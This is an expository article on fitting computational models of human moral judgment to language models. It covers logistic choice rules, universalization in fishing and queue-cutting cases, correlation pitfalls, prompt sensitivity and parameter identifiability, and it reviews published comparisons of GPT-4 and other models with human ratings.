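# Fitting computational cognitive models of human moral judgment to language model behavior

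## What does it mean to fit a model of human moral judgment to a language model?

Computational moral psychology tries to describe how people judge right and wrong, using equations or algorithms precise enough to test. Its basic tool is the cognitive model, a formal account of how a mind turns the features of a case, such as who gains, who loses and which rule is at stake, into a judgment. In recent years, researchers have given the same test cases to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether equations written for people also describe these systems' judgments. Unlike a cognitive model, which is a theory of a mind and often fits on one line, a language model is software with billions of adjustable numbers.

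*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) uses a case in which five people are waiting in line for a single-occupancy bathroom at a concert venue, and someone at the back skips to the front because they need to throw up immediately. The case can be varied by changing only the reason for skipping. The person might want to wash their hands, think they left a jacket inside, have a friend near the front, or have come to clean the bathroom. Psychologists call a short written case like this a vignette, and each version of it, with every varied feature fixed, an item.

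*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested 25 such items on 301 people: seven set at a bathroom, twelve at a deli and six at airport security. Each person saw the items for one location and answered yes or no. The share of people who approved varied by degree from item to item. If people had simply applied the rule "no cutting", nearly everyone would have said no to every item. If they had applied a rule with a built-in exception (cutting is fine as long as you don't want the thing the line is for), the items would have split cleanly into yes and no. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which built a test for language models from these cases and two similar sets, reports that 5% of people would let a traveler skip the line for a flight leaving in three hours, while 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order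 first. A model of these judgments has to explain the full range of percentages and how they change when one feature of a case changes.

Moral philosophy offers three kinds of explanation. A consequentialist weighs outcomes, such as one person's relief against a slightly longer wait for five others. A deontologist checks whether the act breaks a moral rule or has some forbidden property, regardless of the consequences. A contractualist considers whether the people affected would agree to the act, and most people in a line would presumably let a sick stranger go first. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues cite evidence that all three guide people's judgments. In the queue study, Awad and colleagues also had participants rate how each item would affect the cutter and the people waiting, and how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in line. The last rating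 measures universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. It tracked the verdicts most closely, while the cutter's own benefit had no detectable influence on them.

### From answers to a parameter

Suppose, against that finding and only to keep the arithmetic short, that the cutter's benefit is all that counts. Let the chance that a person calls the act acceptable be

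P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × benefit))

This is the logistic choice rule. At zero benefit the chance is 50%, and as the benefit grows the chance rises along an S-shaped curve toward 100%. Here b is a parameter, a number estimated from answers that measures how strongly a factor affects the judgment. If b is zero, benefit has no effect and the chance is 50% for every item, while a very large b means that even a slight benefit brings the chance close to 100%. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses softmax, the version of this rule for several options, to describe someone who usually picks the best option but occasionally makes a mistake or tries something else. Published models of moral judgment often keep the curve but replace benefit with a more complex quantity. For example, Kwon and colleagues give a model for property damage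 that weighs the money offered against the cost of repair.

Researchers estimate b from people's answers. If a hundred people judge an item with benefit 1 and 73 answer yes, the likelihood of a given b is the probability that the equation, with that b, assigns to those answers. This is a product of a hundred numbers smaller than one, so researchers work with its logarithm, here 73 × ln(P) + 27 × ln(1 − P). The result is −69.3 for b = 0, −58.3 for b = 1 and −66.7 for b = 2. The best b is the one that gives the highest value, and here it is almost exactly 1. In maximum likelihood, the most common method, "fitting" means finding that b. The "fit" is how closely the equation, with its best parameters, matches the answers.

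So far the equation has only reproduced the answers people gave. But with b = 1 it also predicts that 88% of people will say yes at benefit 2, an item nobody has answered. If about 88 of the next hundred people say yes, that supports the theory, because the prediction could have been wrong.

Suppose a language model is asked the same two questions a hundred times each and answers yes 73% of the time at both levels of benefit. It matches people exactly on the first question and differs by 15 percentage points on the second, where its majority answer is still the same as theirs. But its answers don't change when the benefit doubles, so it matches one point on the human curve without reproducing how people's judgments change with the benefit.

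Fitting software will return a value of b anyway. The best single value for this language model's answers is about 0.61, which looks like a milder version of the human number. It predicts 65% and 77%, though, where the real answers were 73% twice. Adding a second parameter for a general leaning toward yes exposes the trouble: the leaning comes out at about 1 and the weight on benefit at zero. (With two parameters and two items any pair of percentages would fit perfectly, so this diagnosis would need more items to be worth anything. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case, a "model" with one parameter per choice, which fits everything and explains nothing.)

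### Three grades of match

When researchers report that a language model judges as people do, they may mean that it shows the same effect, that the same equation describes the pattern in its judgments, or that the equation's parameters fall in the human range. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before.

A language model shows the same effect as people when changing a feature of a scenario moves its answers in the same direction as theirs. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described a doctor with ten patients, where the first in line was never the sickest, and raised the severity of everyone's symptoms. On a seven-point scale, people's approval of treating someone other than the first patient rose from 4.2 to 5.4. Approval from OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from 3.4 to 4.8, while the older GPT-3.5 showed no reliable change. The similarity between GPT-4 and people is real but loose. When the question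 was instead about keeping to the order of arrival, people's approval fell from 5.6 to 4.0, while GPT-4's fell only from 7.0 to 6.5. Many equations based on quite different ideas also predict that approval of skipping the order rises with the stakes.

Showing that the same equation describes the pattern takes more, because one formula with free parameters has to predict both people's and the language model's answers item by item. The clearest example comes from outside morality. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and a broad set of language models play a game in which they had to find which of four buttons was biased, and fitted one behavioral model to all of them. One of its parameters captures whether early or late evidence counts for more. The same equation can therefore describe players with very different habits,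 and its parameters describe how they differ, but the parameters do not establish how each player reaches its choices. Guiomar and colleagues warn that similar behavior may not be enough to infer the same underlying computation. Wilson and Collins make the related point that people's mental processes are probably much more complicated than any model of them.

The strictest result a fit could show is that a language model's parameters match people's. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took an established cognitive model of polite speech, which covers situations like telling a friend about their terrible cake, and fitted it to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One parameter runs from 0, for a speaker who wants to seem kind, to 1, for one who wants to seem informative. For people it was 0.49 when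 they were told to be informative and 0.37 when they were told to be kind. The same instructions moved the language models' parameters in consistent directions, but further than they moved people's, so the human values did not carry over. The equation itself carried over reasonably well, with an average squared error of 0.03 on answers held back from the fitting, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters.

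A "range" also implies a spread. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports parameter estimates for people and several language models on a decision task, again not a moral one. On one parameter, people averaged 2.93 with a standard deviation of 1.40, while a GPT model averaged 4.98 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. On another, a second GPT model averaged 0.498, close to the human average of 0.496, but with about 1/150 of the human spread. The second model therefore resembles a hypothetical average person on that parameter without reproducing the variation among real people.

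The estimates crowded just under 5 are also suspicious, because they look as if they ran into an upper limit in the fitting procedure. Wilson and Collins call estimates at the limits a frequent red flag. They recommend parameter recovery, which means simulating answers with a known parameter value, fitting the model to them, and checking whether the fit returns that value. Recovery tends to fail when answers are nearly unanimous. In the logistic example, b = 6 and b = 60 both predict more than 99% yes at benefit 1, and no practical number of answers at that benefit level will distinguish them. Language models often give nearly unanimous answers. In a second case from Wu and colleagues, about a man offered money to paint his neighbors' doors, GPT-4 gave refusing the offer the top rating of 7 every time, at both low and high stakes, which left no variation to test.

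A moral benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and it measures none of the things described above. Its score is usually the share of answers that agree with the key. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard. Only 23 looked at whether a language model weighs the morally relevant features of a case.

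The test set of Jin and colleagues shows what a verdict score can hide, even when the items vary features systematically. Its key reduces each human percentage to "permissible" or "not permissible", so an item that 5% of people approved counts the same as one that 32% approved. The right answer is "not permissible" for 61% of the 148 items, so a program that always answers no scores 61%. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model of that period, scored 64%, and in nearly all its errors it refused an exception that people would grant. In terms of the worked example, this behavior is close to a strong leaning toward no with hardly any weight on anything else. Jin and colleagues saw the problem, and also compared the language models' probabilities with the human percentages. By 2024 the benchmark looked much easier, and Kwon and colleagues measured 84% for GPT-4. In the same paper, on a separate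 case about overfishing, they found that GPT-4's own verdicts did not respond to the features that move people's.

### Why the averages could match anyway

A language model is trained in stages. First, a training program runs a neural network over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights, which are its internal numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on preferences, which makes the kinds of answer that raters favor more probable. Murthy and colleagues ran the later stages on two open models and found that the choice of starting model seemed to matter more for the resulting trade-offs than the preference data or the training algorithm. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that next-word prediction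 doesn't require a model to answer a moral question by weighing the values at stake. People have written a great deal about line-cutters, and a network that has learned how such discussions usually go can give "yes" a probability of 73% in much the same way that it gives "pepper" a high probability after "salt and".

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the facsimile problem. It is hard to tell from the answer alone whether a language model has reasoned about a moral problem or reproduced a pattern from its training data. This shows only that the model may be reproducing a pattern, not that it is. A network might best predict human judgments across endless variations of a case by computing something like benefit against cost, and training would then strengthen that computation. Researchers can test for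 this by using items that are unlikely to appear in any training text and varying their features. UAB Reporter (2026), covering a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a plan to do this by varying some features that should matter and some that should not. For example, the day of the week should not affect whether deceit is acceptable.

There is evidence that a language model's moral judgments can be consistent on average even when its individual answers are not. Wasson and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5.2, repeatedly choose the morally worse of two violations in twelve sets of vignettes. If a language model ranks the violations by wrongness, its choices must be transitive, meaning that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. Across the five models' 60 sets of answers, only 36 fitted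 a single ranking even loosely, and 8 did so firmly. Swapping which option came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across its sets, four of the five had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, which is also where most people put them. These average rankings matched none that the same models had produced on any single set. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a loose ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. All five models answered without the step-by-step reasoning that current systems can use, and using it might change the results.

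Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found another kind of mismatch, this time in the motives that people and language models attribute to the same act. People and five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read about a physician who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. Both people and the models rated the physician's moral character higher for reporting, and people's ratings rose by 1.23 points on a six-point scale. But people rated the reporting physician as no more motivated to help others (a change of −0.01) and as more hostile toward the colleague (+0.66). All five models rated the reporting physician as more motivated to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and their hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. Wu and Dreher argue that rescaling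 the models' ratings to the human average would leave most of this gap in place, because the disagreement is about which motives go with the act.

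## Why is a high correlation with human judgments not enough?

Researchers who compare a language model's moral judgments with people's often report one number, the correlation between the two sets of average ratings. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line when one set is plotted against the other. If the points fall exactly on a rising line, the correlation is 1, whatever the line's slope or height.

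Suppose people's average ratings of five acts on a seven-point scale are 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and a language model's are 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. The correlation is exactly 1, and both sets average 4. But the language model gives the worst act the lowest possible rating and the best act the highest, while people were lukewarm about both. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is 1.41 scale points. The squared error always splits into three parts:

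mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × (product of the spreads) × (1 − correlation)

Here "spread" means the standard deviation, which is 0.71 for people and 2.12 for the language model. The square of their difference is 2, and the other two parts are zero. Correlation affects only the last part. The first two also matter for fitting a cognitive model, because this language model's ratings rise three times as fast as people's, so any weight estimated from them would be three times as large as one estimated from people's ratings.

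Matthew Grizzard and colleagues reported a real case in the journal *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were high, yet on 52 of the 60 situations the predictions clearly missed the human average. They tended to be too high for good and neutral acts and too low for bad ones, much as in the invented example. One of the language models used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. (Some of that contrast comes from averaging, since a mean of hundreds of ratings can land on almost any decimal.)

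It is reasonable to use correlation because a rating of 6 has no fixed meaning, and a language model that uses the ends of the scale more often than people do may still agree with them about which acts are worse. A researcher can correct for this difference by shrinking the language model's ratings toward the middle, but shrinking can't separate two situations that got the same score.

A high correlation is also easy to reach when every item is either very good or very bad. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 30 acts from a larger set on which GPT-3.5 had earlier reached a correlation of 0.95 with people. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about ten million answers from psychology experiments. Their ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, correlated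 with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. But none of the 30 average human ratings fell between −1.96 and 2.40, so a program that rated every good act 4 and every bad act −4 would also have reached 0.99.

Schröder and colleagues then changed a word or two in each item to change its meaning. Cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", and people's average rating went from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all the items, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Many of the new items are odd (one has an elderly mosquito missing an elevator), and a language model might treat the oddity as a typing error, although the instructions said that it wasn't one. Stronger language models might also do better than these four. Still,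 the original items could not have shown that the models' ratings move less than people's when the meaning changes.

Schröder and colleagues also ran a crude test of whether one equation describes both people and language models. They used a straight line to predict the reworded ratings from the original ones, first fitting one line to people and a language model together, then a separate line to each. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama and Centaur.

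### Similar answers, different weights

In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the weights behind the answers. They took 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. In one dilemma, a teenager is about to set off an explosive charge by accident, and the only way to save yourself and a crowd is to kill him by dropping a cinderblock on his head. Of the people asked, 72% found this permissible. Two experts marked the features of every story. In this one, the death is inevitable, is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect, and takes personal force.

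Nie and colleagues scored agreement by sorting the answers to each story into yes, no or ambiguous (40% to 60% yes). GPT-4 did best on the dilemmas, matching people on 42% of them. But 29 of the 62 dilemmas were ambiguous, so a program that called everything ambiguous would have scored 47%. Other measures gave a different ranking. A model that stays near 50% is never very far off when predicting the share of yes answers. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, had an average error of 0.32 on these predictions, against GPT-4's 0.31, even though it did slightly worse than chance at telling the dilemmas most people approved of from those most people rejected.

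Nie and colleagues estimated the weight of each feature as a difference between two averages:

weight = average chance of "yes" with the feature − average chance of "yes" with its alternative

The weight for inevitable harm, for example, is the average answer over all stories in which the victim would have died anyway, minus the average over all stories in which the death was avoidable. Models that matched people's answers about equally often still had different weights. On the causal stories, text-davinci-003 matched people 41% of the time and GPT-4 43%. But people and GPT-4 tended to name an event that broke a human-made rule as the cause, while text-davinci-003 tended to name an event that was merely unusual. On the dilemmas, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 1 had similar agreement with people (40% and 37%). Claude 1, like people, was more permissive when the act also saved the person doing it,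 while GPT-3.5-turbo was more permissive when the act saved only others. No language model shared people's preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means.

These weights are rough because the dilemmas came from only four papers. If the dilemmas with inevitable harm also happened to be the ones where you save yourself, either feature could explain a difference between the averages. A cleaner method is to change one feature within the same story. Sauter and Schirmer did this with 22 language models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). They made the benefits of breaking a rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. In a survey on 20 of the stories, involving family moved people most toward breaking the rule (12 percentage points), and spelling out the benefits moved them least (8 points). Most of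 the language models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the original stories, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the change. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched people on only 35% of the original stories but had higher correlations than GPT-4o-mini on two of the three changes.

### How an answer becomes a number

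A researcher can read the probabilities that a language model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token (a word or piece of a word), or have the model answer many times and count the answers. The two methods should agree when the answer is the first token. When the model reasons first, its answer also depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so reading the probabilities once doesn't show how much the answer varies. Nie and colleagues read probabilities from the older models but had to ask the chat models for a verdict, and they warned against comparing the two groups.

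Sampling brings in a setting called temperature, which makes the answers more or less predictable. The program divides the language model's internal score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. With only "yes" and "no" in play, and the benefit model from the first section, this gives

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × benefit / T))

so what a researcher estimates is b/T, not b. Sauter and Schirmer sampled at a temperature of 1, and other studies described below used 0.6 and 0.4. A language model with a true weight of 1 would come out at 1, 1.7 and 2.5. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single weight lies in the human range unless the temperature is fixed for some good reason. The ratio of two weights is safer, because the temperature cancels out.

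Repeated answers from one language model can't be treated as answers from different people. On the original beard item, ten runs of GPT-4o-mini had a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 1.80 among people. A hundred runs give a precise estimate of how one model tends to answer one wording of one item, but they can't replace testing more items or wordings. A researcher who counts those runs as a hundred participants will get a very small margin of error for the wrong quantity. Whether a language model can reproduce the variation between people is a separate question.

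The wording of a prompt alone can determine which moral preferences a model appears to have. In the Moral Machine experiment, people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An earlier study gave such choices to language models and found preferences partly like people's. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reproduced that study's results for Llama 2 7B, then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, and it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

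Oh and Demberg also tested 16 versions of the prompt, varying details such as the labels, the order of the options and the marks between sections. Llama 3.1 70B, the most stable of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 13% of the scenarios. A control in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* makes it unlikely that the model had simply misunderstood the task. When one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels. Its answers were also steadier where it had a clear preference, so labels probably have the most influence where its preference is weak. For pairs that differed only in whether humans or pets would die, changing the prompt flipped an average of 16% of answers, compared with 70% for pairs that differed only in gender.

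Larger models come closer to human preferences on average. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations by the distance between their preferences and people's. Unlike a correlation, this distance reflects differences in level and spread. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a distance about a fifth smaller. But a model's average preference can still combine several different ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes pairs of language models with similar overall Moral Machine rankings, although each model contains several rankings, some of which conflict.

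Better models are also robust to trivial edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the models were rerun on the same input. Changing the narrator's point of view flipped 24%. The form of the request had an even larger effect. Prompts that differed in where the instructions appeared, or in whether the explanation came before the verdict, led to the same verdict only 68% of the time.

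Not every such flip is a fault. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases prove nothing if readers could reasonably interpret the paraphrases differently, and a change of narrator may well be such a case. Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral judgments also shift with order and wording. The practical remedy is to average over wordings and orders. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per story, ten for each combination of three question forms and two orders.

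### What a sound comparison needs

An item helps to choose between two cognitive models only if they predict different answers to it. Adding many items on which they agree would only raise both models' correlations with human judgments. For example, a model that bases blame on output and one that bases it on effort both predict blame for a strong person who doesn't bother to lift a box, but only the output model predicts blame for a weak person who strains and fails. Similarly, people and language models looked alike in their ratings of the whistleblowing physician's character but differed on questions about motives.

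The items must also allow the parameters to be told apart. Oh and Demberg discovered that the earlier Moral Machine study had broken this rule by accident. In all 24,831 of its scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group always had the same label. Suppose the choice depends on a weight u for the group and a weight v for the label:

P(choose the first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u × group + v × label)))

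If "group" and "label" are equal in every scenario (both 1 or both −1), only the sum u + v affects the prediction. A judge who cares only about who dies (u = 2, v = 0) and one who cares only about the label (u = 0, v = 2) give each answer with the same probability, so no amount of data from these scenarios can distinguish them. Statisticians say that u and v are not identifiable. In this case, Llama 2's habit of picking one label looked like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg fixed the problem by generating new scenarios in which each group had each label about half the time.

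Parameter recovery can expose such a flaw before anyone answers a question. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, which studies a test of implicit attitudes, sets out four steps: estimate parameters from real participants, simulate answers from those estimates, fit the cognitive model to the simulated answers, and compare the new estimates with the old. In the original Moral Machine design, a simulated judge with weights of 2 and 0 might be estimated to have weights of 1 and 1. A similar method tests whether whole models can be told apart. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* simulated 120 data sets from each of two rival accounts of learning and fitted both accounts to all of them. Model comparison identified the correct account in 104 of the 120 data sets from one and 101 of the 120 from the other. Even with a good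 design, it therefore picked the wrong account about one time in seven, so a narrow advantage on a single data set is weak evidence for a model.

Human averages contain noise, which puts a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how well anything can predict them. If reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that would remain with an unlimited number of people, the highest expected correlation, even for a perfect model, is the square root of the reliability. For the reworded items of Schröder and colleagues, with roughly 187 raters each, the ceiling is about 0.99, so noise in the human data can't explain correlations of 0.46 to 0.64. Noise matters more in the survey by Sauter and Schirmer, which had 132 participants who each saw one of four versions of a story. If the versions were evenly distributed, 33 people judged each, and the standard error of a shift between two versions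 could be as large as 12 percentage points, the same as the largest average shift. A perfect model of people would have had a modest correlation there too. Noise also affects the categories in *MoCa*. With 25 answers per story, a story that splits the population exactly in half would fall outside the "ambiguous" band 23% of the time.

Finally, extra parameters can make a poor cognitive model look good. One protection is to fit the model to some items and test it on others. All answers to an item should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model can do well by learning that item's average. Holding out a whole setting is better still, for instance by fitting the model to the bathroom and deli queues and testing it on the airport queue.

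Another protection is a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of answers) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

and the model with the lowest value wins. Take the imaginary language model from the first section, which answered yes 73 times out of 100 at both levels of benefit. A cognitive model with only a weight on benefit has a BIC of 242.6. One with both a weight on benefit and a general leaning toward yes fits the answers perfectly but pays for its second parameter, and its BIC is 243.9, slightly worse. A leaning alone scores 238.6 and wins, which is the right result, since benefit had no effect on the answers. Without the leaning-only model in the contest, the BIC would have picked the benefit model, which is wrong. The calculation also treats the 200 answers as independent, although they are repeated runs on just two items. Testing on new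 items is the better safeguard in that case, because repeating old questions can't inflate the score.

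## Do language models ask what would happen if everyone broke the rule?

One vote almost never changes an election result, yet many people think it is wrong not to vote. They tend to explain this by asking, "What if everybody did that?" The queue study by Awad and colleagues suggested that the same question affects how people judge cutting in line. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, expressed this reasoning as an equation and tested it with a story about fishing.

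Twenty vacationers fish in a lake without depleting it. Then a more powerful hook goes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, the fish population is unaffected, but if more than seven do, it collapses by the end of the summer. Levine and colleagues call the range in between the harm threshold. One vacationer, John, wants the hook and learns from talking to the other 19 that none of them will use it, so his using it would do no harm. In one version of the story, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other version, they would all like to catch more, but each has decided against using the hook out of concern for the lake.

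To universalize, a person first counts the interested parties, meaning everyone who would use the hook if they felt free to. Call that number n. The next step is to estimate U(n), how well off the whole group would be if all of them did, and to compare it with U(0), how well off the group is if nobody does. The logistic curve then turns the difference into a chance of approval:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

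Here τ is the weight on the difference and β is a general leaning, with negative values favoring approval. Set U at 0 for a healthy lake and −1 for a collapsed one, and let τ be 1.39 and β be −1.15. If nobody else is interested, the difference is 0 and the chance of approval is 76%. If 19 others are, the difference is 1 and the chance falls to 44%. Those are the percentages that Levine and colleagues found among 608 people. (The two parameters here were picked to give exactly that, so the match is no evidence for the equation.)

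The variable n counts only the people who would want to act, which matters in cases like dentistry. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but people don't think dentistry is wrong, because few want to be dentists even though all are free to.

### What the rival theories predict

A person who judges by outcomes finds that John's hook makes no difference to the lake, however many others are interested. A person who judges by rules finds that the town has no rule against the hook. Neither has a reason to judge the two versions differently. A pessimist might assume that everyone who is tempted will eventually use the hook, and ask whether John's use would be the one that causes the lake to collapse. By this reasoning, the hook is wrong only when n is inside the harm threshold. With 19 others tempted, the lake would collapse even without John, so he could use the hook too, but people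 did not judge the case this way.

Social norms are harder to rule out. If 19 people want something but refrain, John might infer that the town disapproves. Levine and colleagues wrote two stories in which everyone else refuses the hook because they are committed to traditional fishing. The stories differ only in the consequences of using the hooks. 93% of people approved of John using one when any number of hooks would have been harmless, compared with 51% when more than five would have destroyed the fish population.

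In the most detailed test, 350 people judged using the hook at six values of n, the number of interested people, from 0 to 19. The lake collapsed at seven hooks for some participants and at 13 for others. Under universalization, when n is eight, using the hook is wrong at the first lake and acceptable at the second. Approval did fall fastest where n crossed each lake's threshold. But 55% of people approved at every value of n and 18% at none. Levine and colleagues fitted the equation only to the remaining 27%, whose answers varied, with the same τ and β for both lakes. It fitted better when U came from other participants' estimates instead of the idealized curve. Those estimates began to fall before the threshold, as if people didn't quite trust the stated limit.

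The average is therefore misleading. A large majority of people ignored n and a minority responded to it strongly, whereas a τ of 1.39 describes a group of mild universalizers. Some of those who always disapproved may have been judging by outcomes, since about 15% of the people who estimated U thought that even a single hook would do harm.

U also includes effects on people other than the person acting. In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business, but approval still dropped from 71% when the others had no interest in the oil to 42% when they did.

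Levine and colleagues also told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that the other kids walk on. In the first story they heard, children were more likely to say this was okay if no one else wanted a rock, and the effect did not depend on age. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from adults. Of the 180 children who judged both versions of the story, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

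### Letting everyone leave the line

The fishing story states what happens at each number of hooks, but in ordinary life people have to work that out for themselves. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this, using videos of a simulated world in which eight agents line up to collect water and no two can stand on the same square. On each of 39 maps, one agent leaves the line and heads straight for the water, and people rated how acceptable this was.

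To measure universalizability, the researchers ran a simulation in which all eight agents were free to leave. Each agent plans the shortest path to the water, treats the others as obstacles, takes a step and plans again. The score, averaged over five runs, is

universalizability = (total time if all stay in line − total time if all may leave) / (last agent's time if all stay in line)

Everyone can leave the line without trouble at a large open pond, but if they all leave it at a well behind a narrow gap, they block one another and the score is strongly negative. Kwon and colleagues computed similar scores for the video itself, where only one agent left the line. These scores measured the change in total time (aggregate welfare), the places and time that others lost, and the change in inequality.

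One map distinguishes the two ways of judging especially clearly. The only well is at the end of a narrow path, and an agent goes in ahead of its turn. People judged this wrong even though it reduces the total time, makes the finishing times more equal and sets the others back very little, but the agents would jam the path if they all tried it.

Across the 39 maps, universalizability alone correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.65, and aggregate welfare alone at 0.73. A regression on all five measures reached 0.89, compared with 0.84 without universalizability. Universalizability therefore improves the prediction from the outcome measures but does not replace them. The regression's weights on individual measures are less reliable, because the measures overlap and there are few maps. For example, the weight on time lost changes sign when aggregate welfare is dropped.

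A second group of people rated how things would go if everyone felt free to leave the line, and their ratings correlated with the simulation at 0.84. But on the same map, these ratings also varied with how well things had gone for the one agent that left. People may be partly basing their judgments of the hypothetical on the actual outcome.

### GPT-4 could describe the collapse

In the second experiment of *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2024), Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4 the fishing story, asked it how well off the group would be if various numbers of people used the hook, and put its answers into the universalization equation. GPT-4's estimates followed the experimenters' idealized curve almost exactly, more closely than people's did. But the equation predicted human verdicts slightly less well with GPT-4's estimates than with people's. The average error was 0.13 with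 GPT-4's and 0.06 with people's, and the correlations were 0.92 and 0.96. This is apparently because people making these judgments expect the group to become worse off even before the number of hook users reaches the threshold.

GPT-4 could therefore supply the inputs, at least when the story states the thresholds. Working out the consequences from a map, as people did with the water lines, would be a harder test. The equation produced the verdicts, so its success is not evidence of how GPT-4 itself judges.

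When Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the verdicts directly, the average error was 0.44 and only half fell on the same side as people's. They describe GPT-4 as completely unresponsive, which is a little too strong, because its verdicts still correlated with people's at 0.66, and answers that never changed would show no correlation. Its verdicts most likely moved in roughly the right direction but by far too little. GPT-4 failed to match people's average verdicts, but it might still have resembled many individuals, since 73% of the people in the most detailed fishing study gave the same verdict at every value of n.

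### A Kantian weight in economic games

No published study seems to have taken the next step, which is to vary the number of interested parties and fit the universalization curve to a language model's own verdicts. The closest fit concerns money. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play three classic economic games and fitted an equation that other researchers had already fitted to 112 people. In outline, it is

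value of a strategy = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy) − envy − guilt

The last two terms are penalties for ending up with less or more than the other player. The parameter κ measures how much a player cares about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 75 points each and two defectors get 30 each, so a κ of 0.10 adds 4.5 points to the value of cooperating.

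The estimate of κ was 0.10 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4o, but this may not mean that GPT-4o has the same concern at half strength. When moving first in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 94% to 100% of the time whatever the payoffs were. People cooperated 18% to 43% of the time, and tended to do so more when the payoff for cooperating was higher. Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was following a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, and they caution against reading the parameters as its real preferences. Any such rule did not carry over to two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated in the same games, except that they accepted the offers they were made.

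### Telling agents about everyone else

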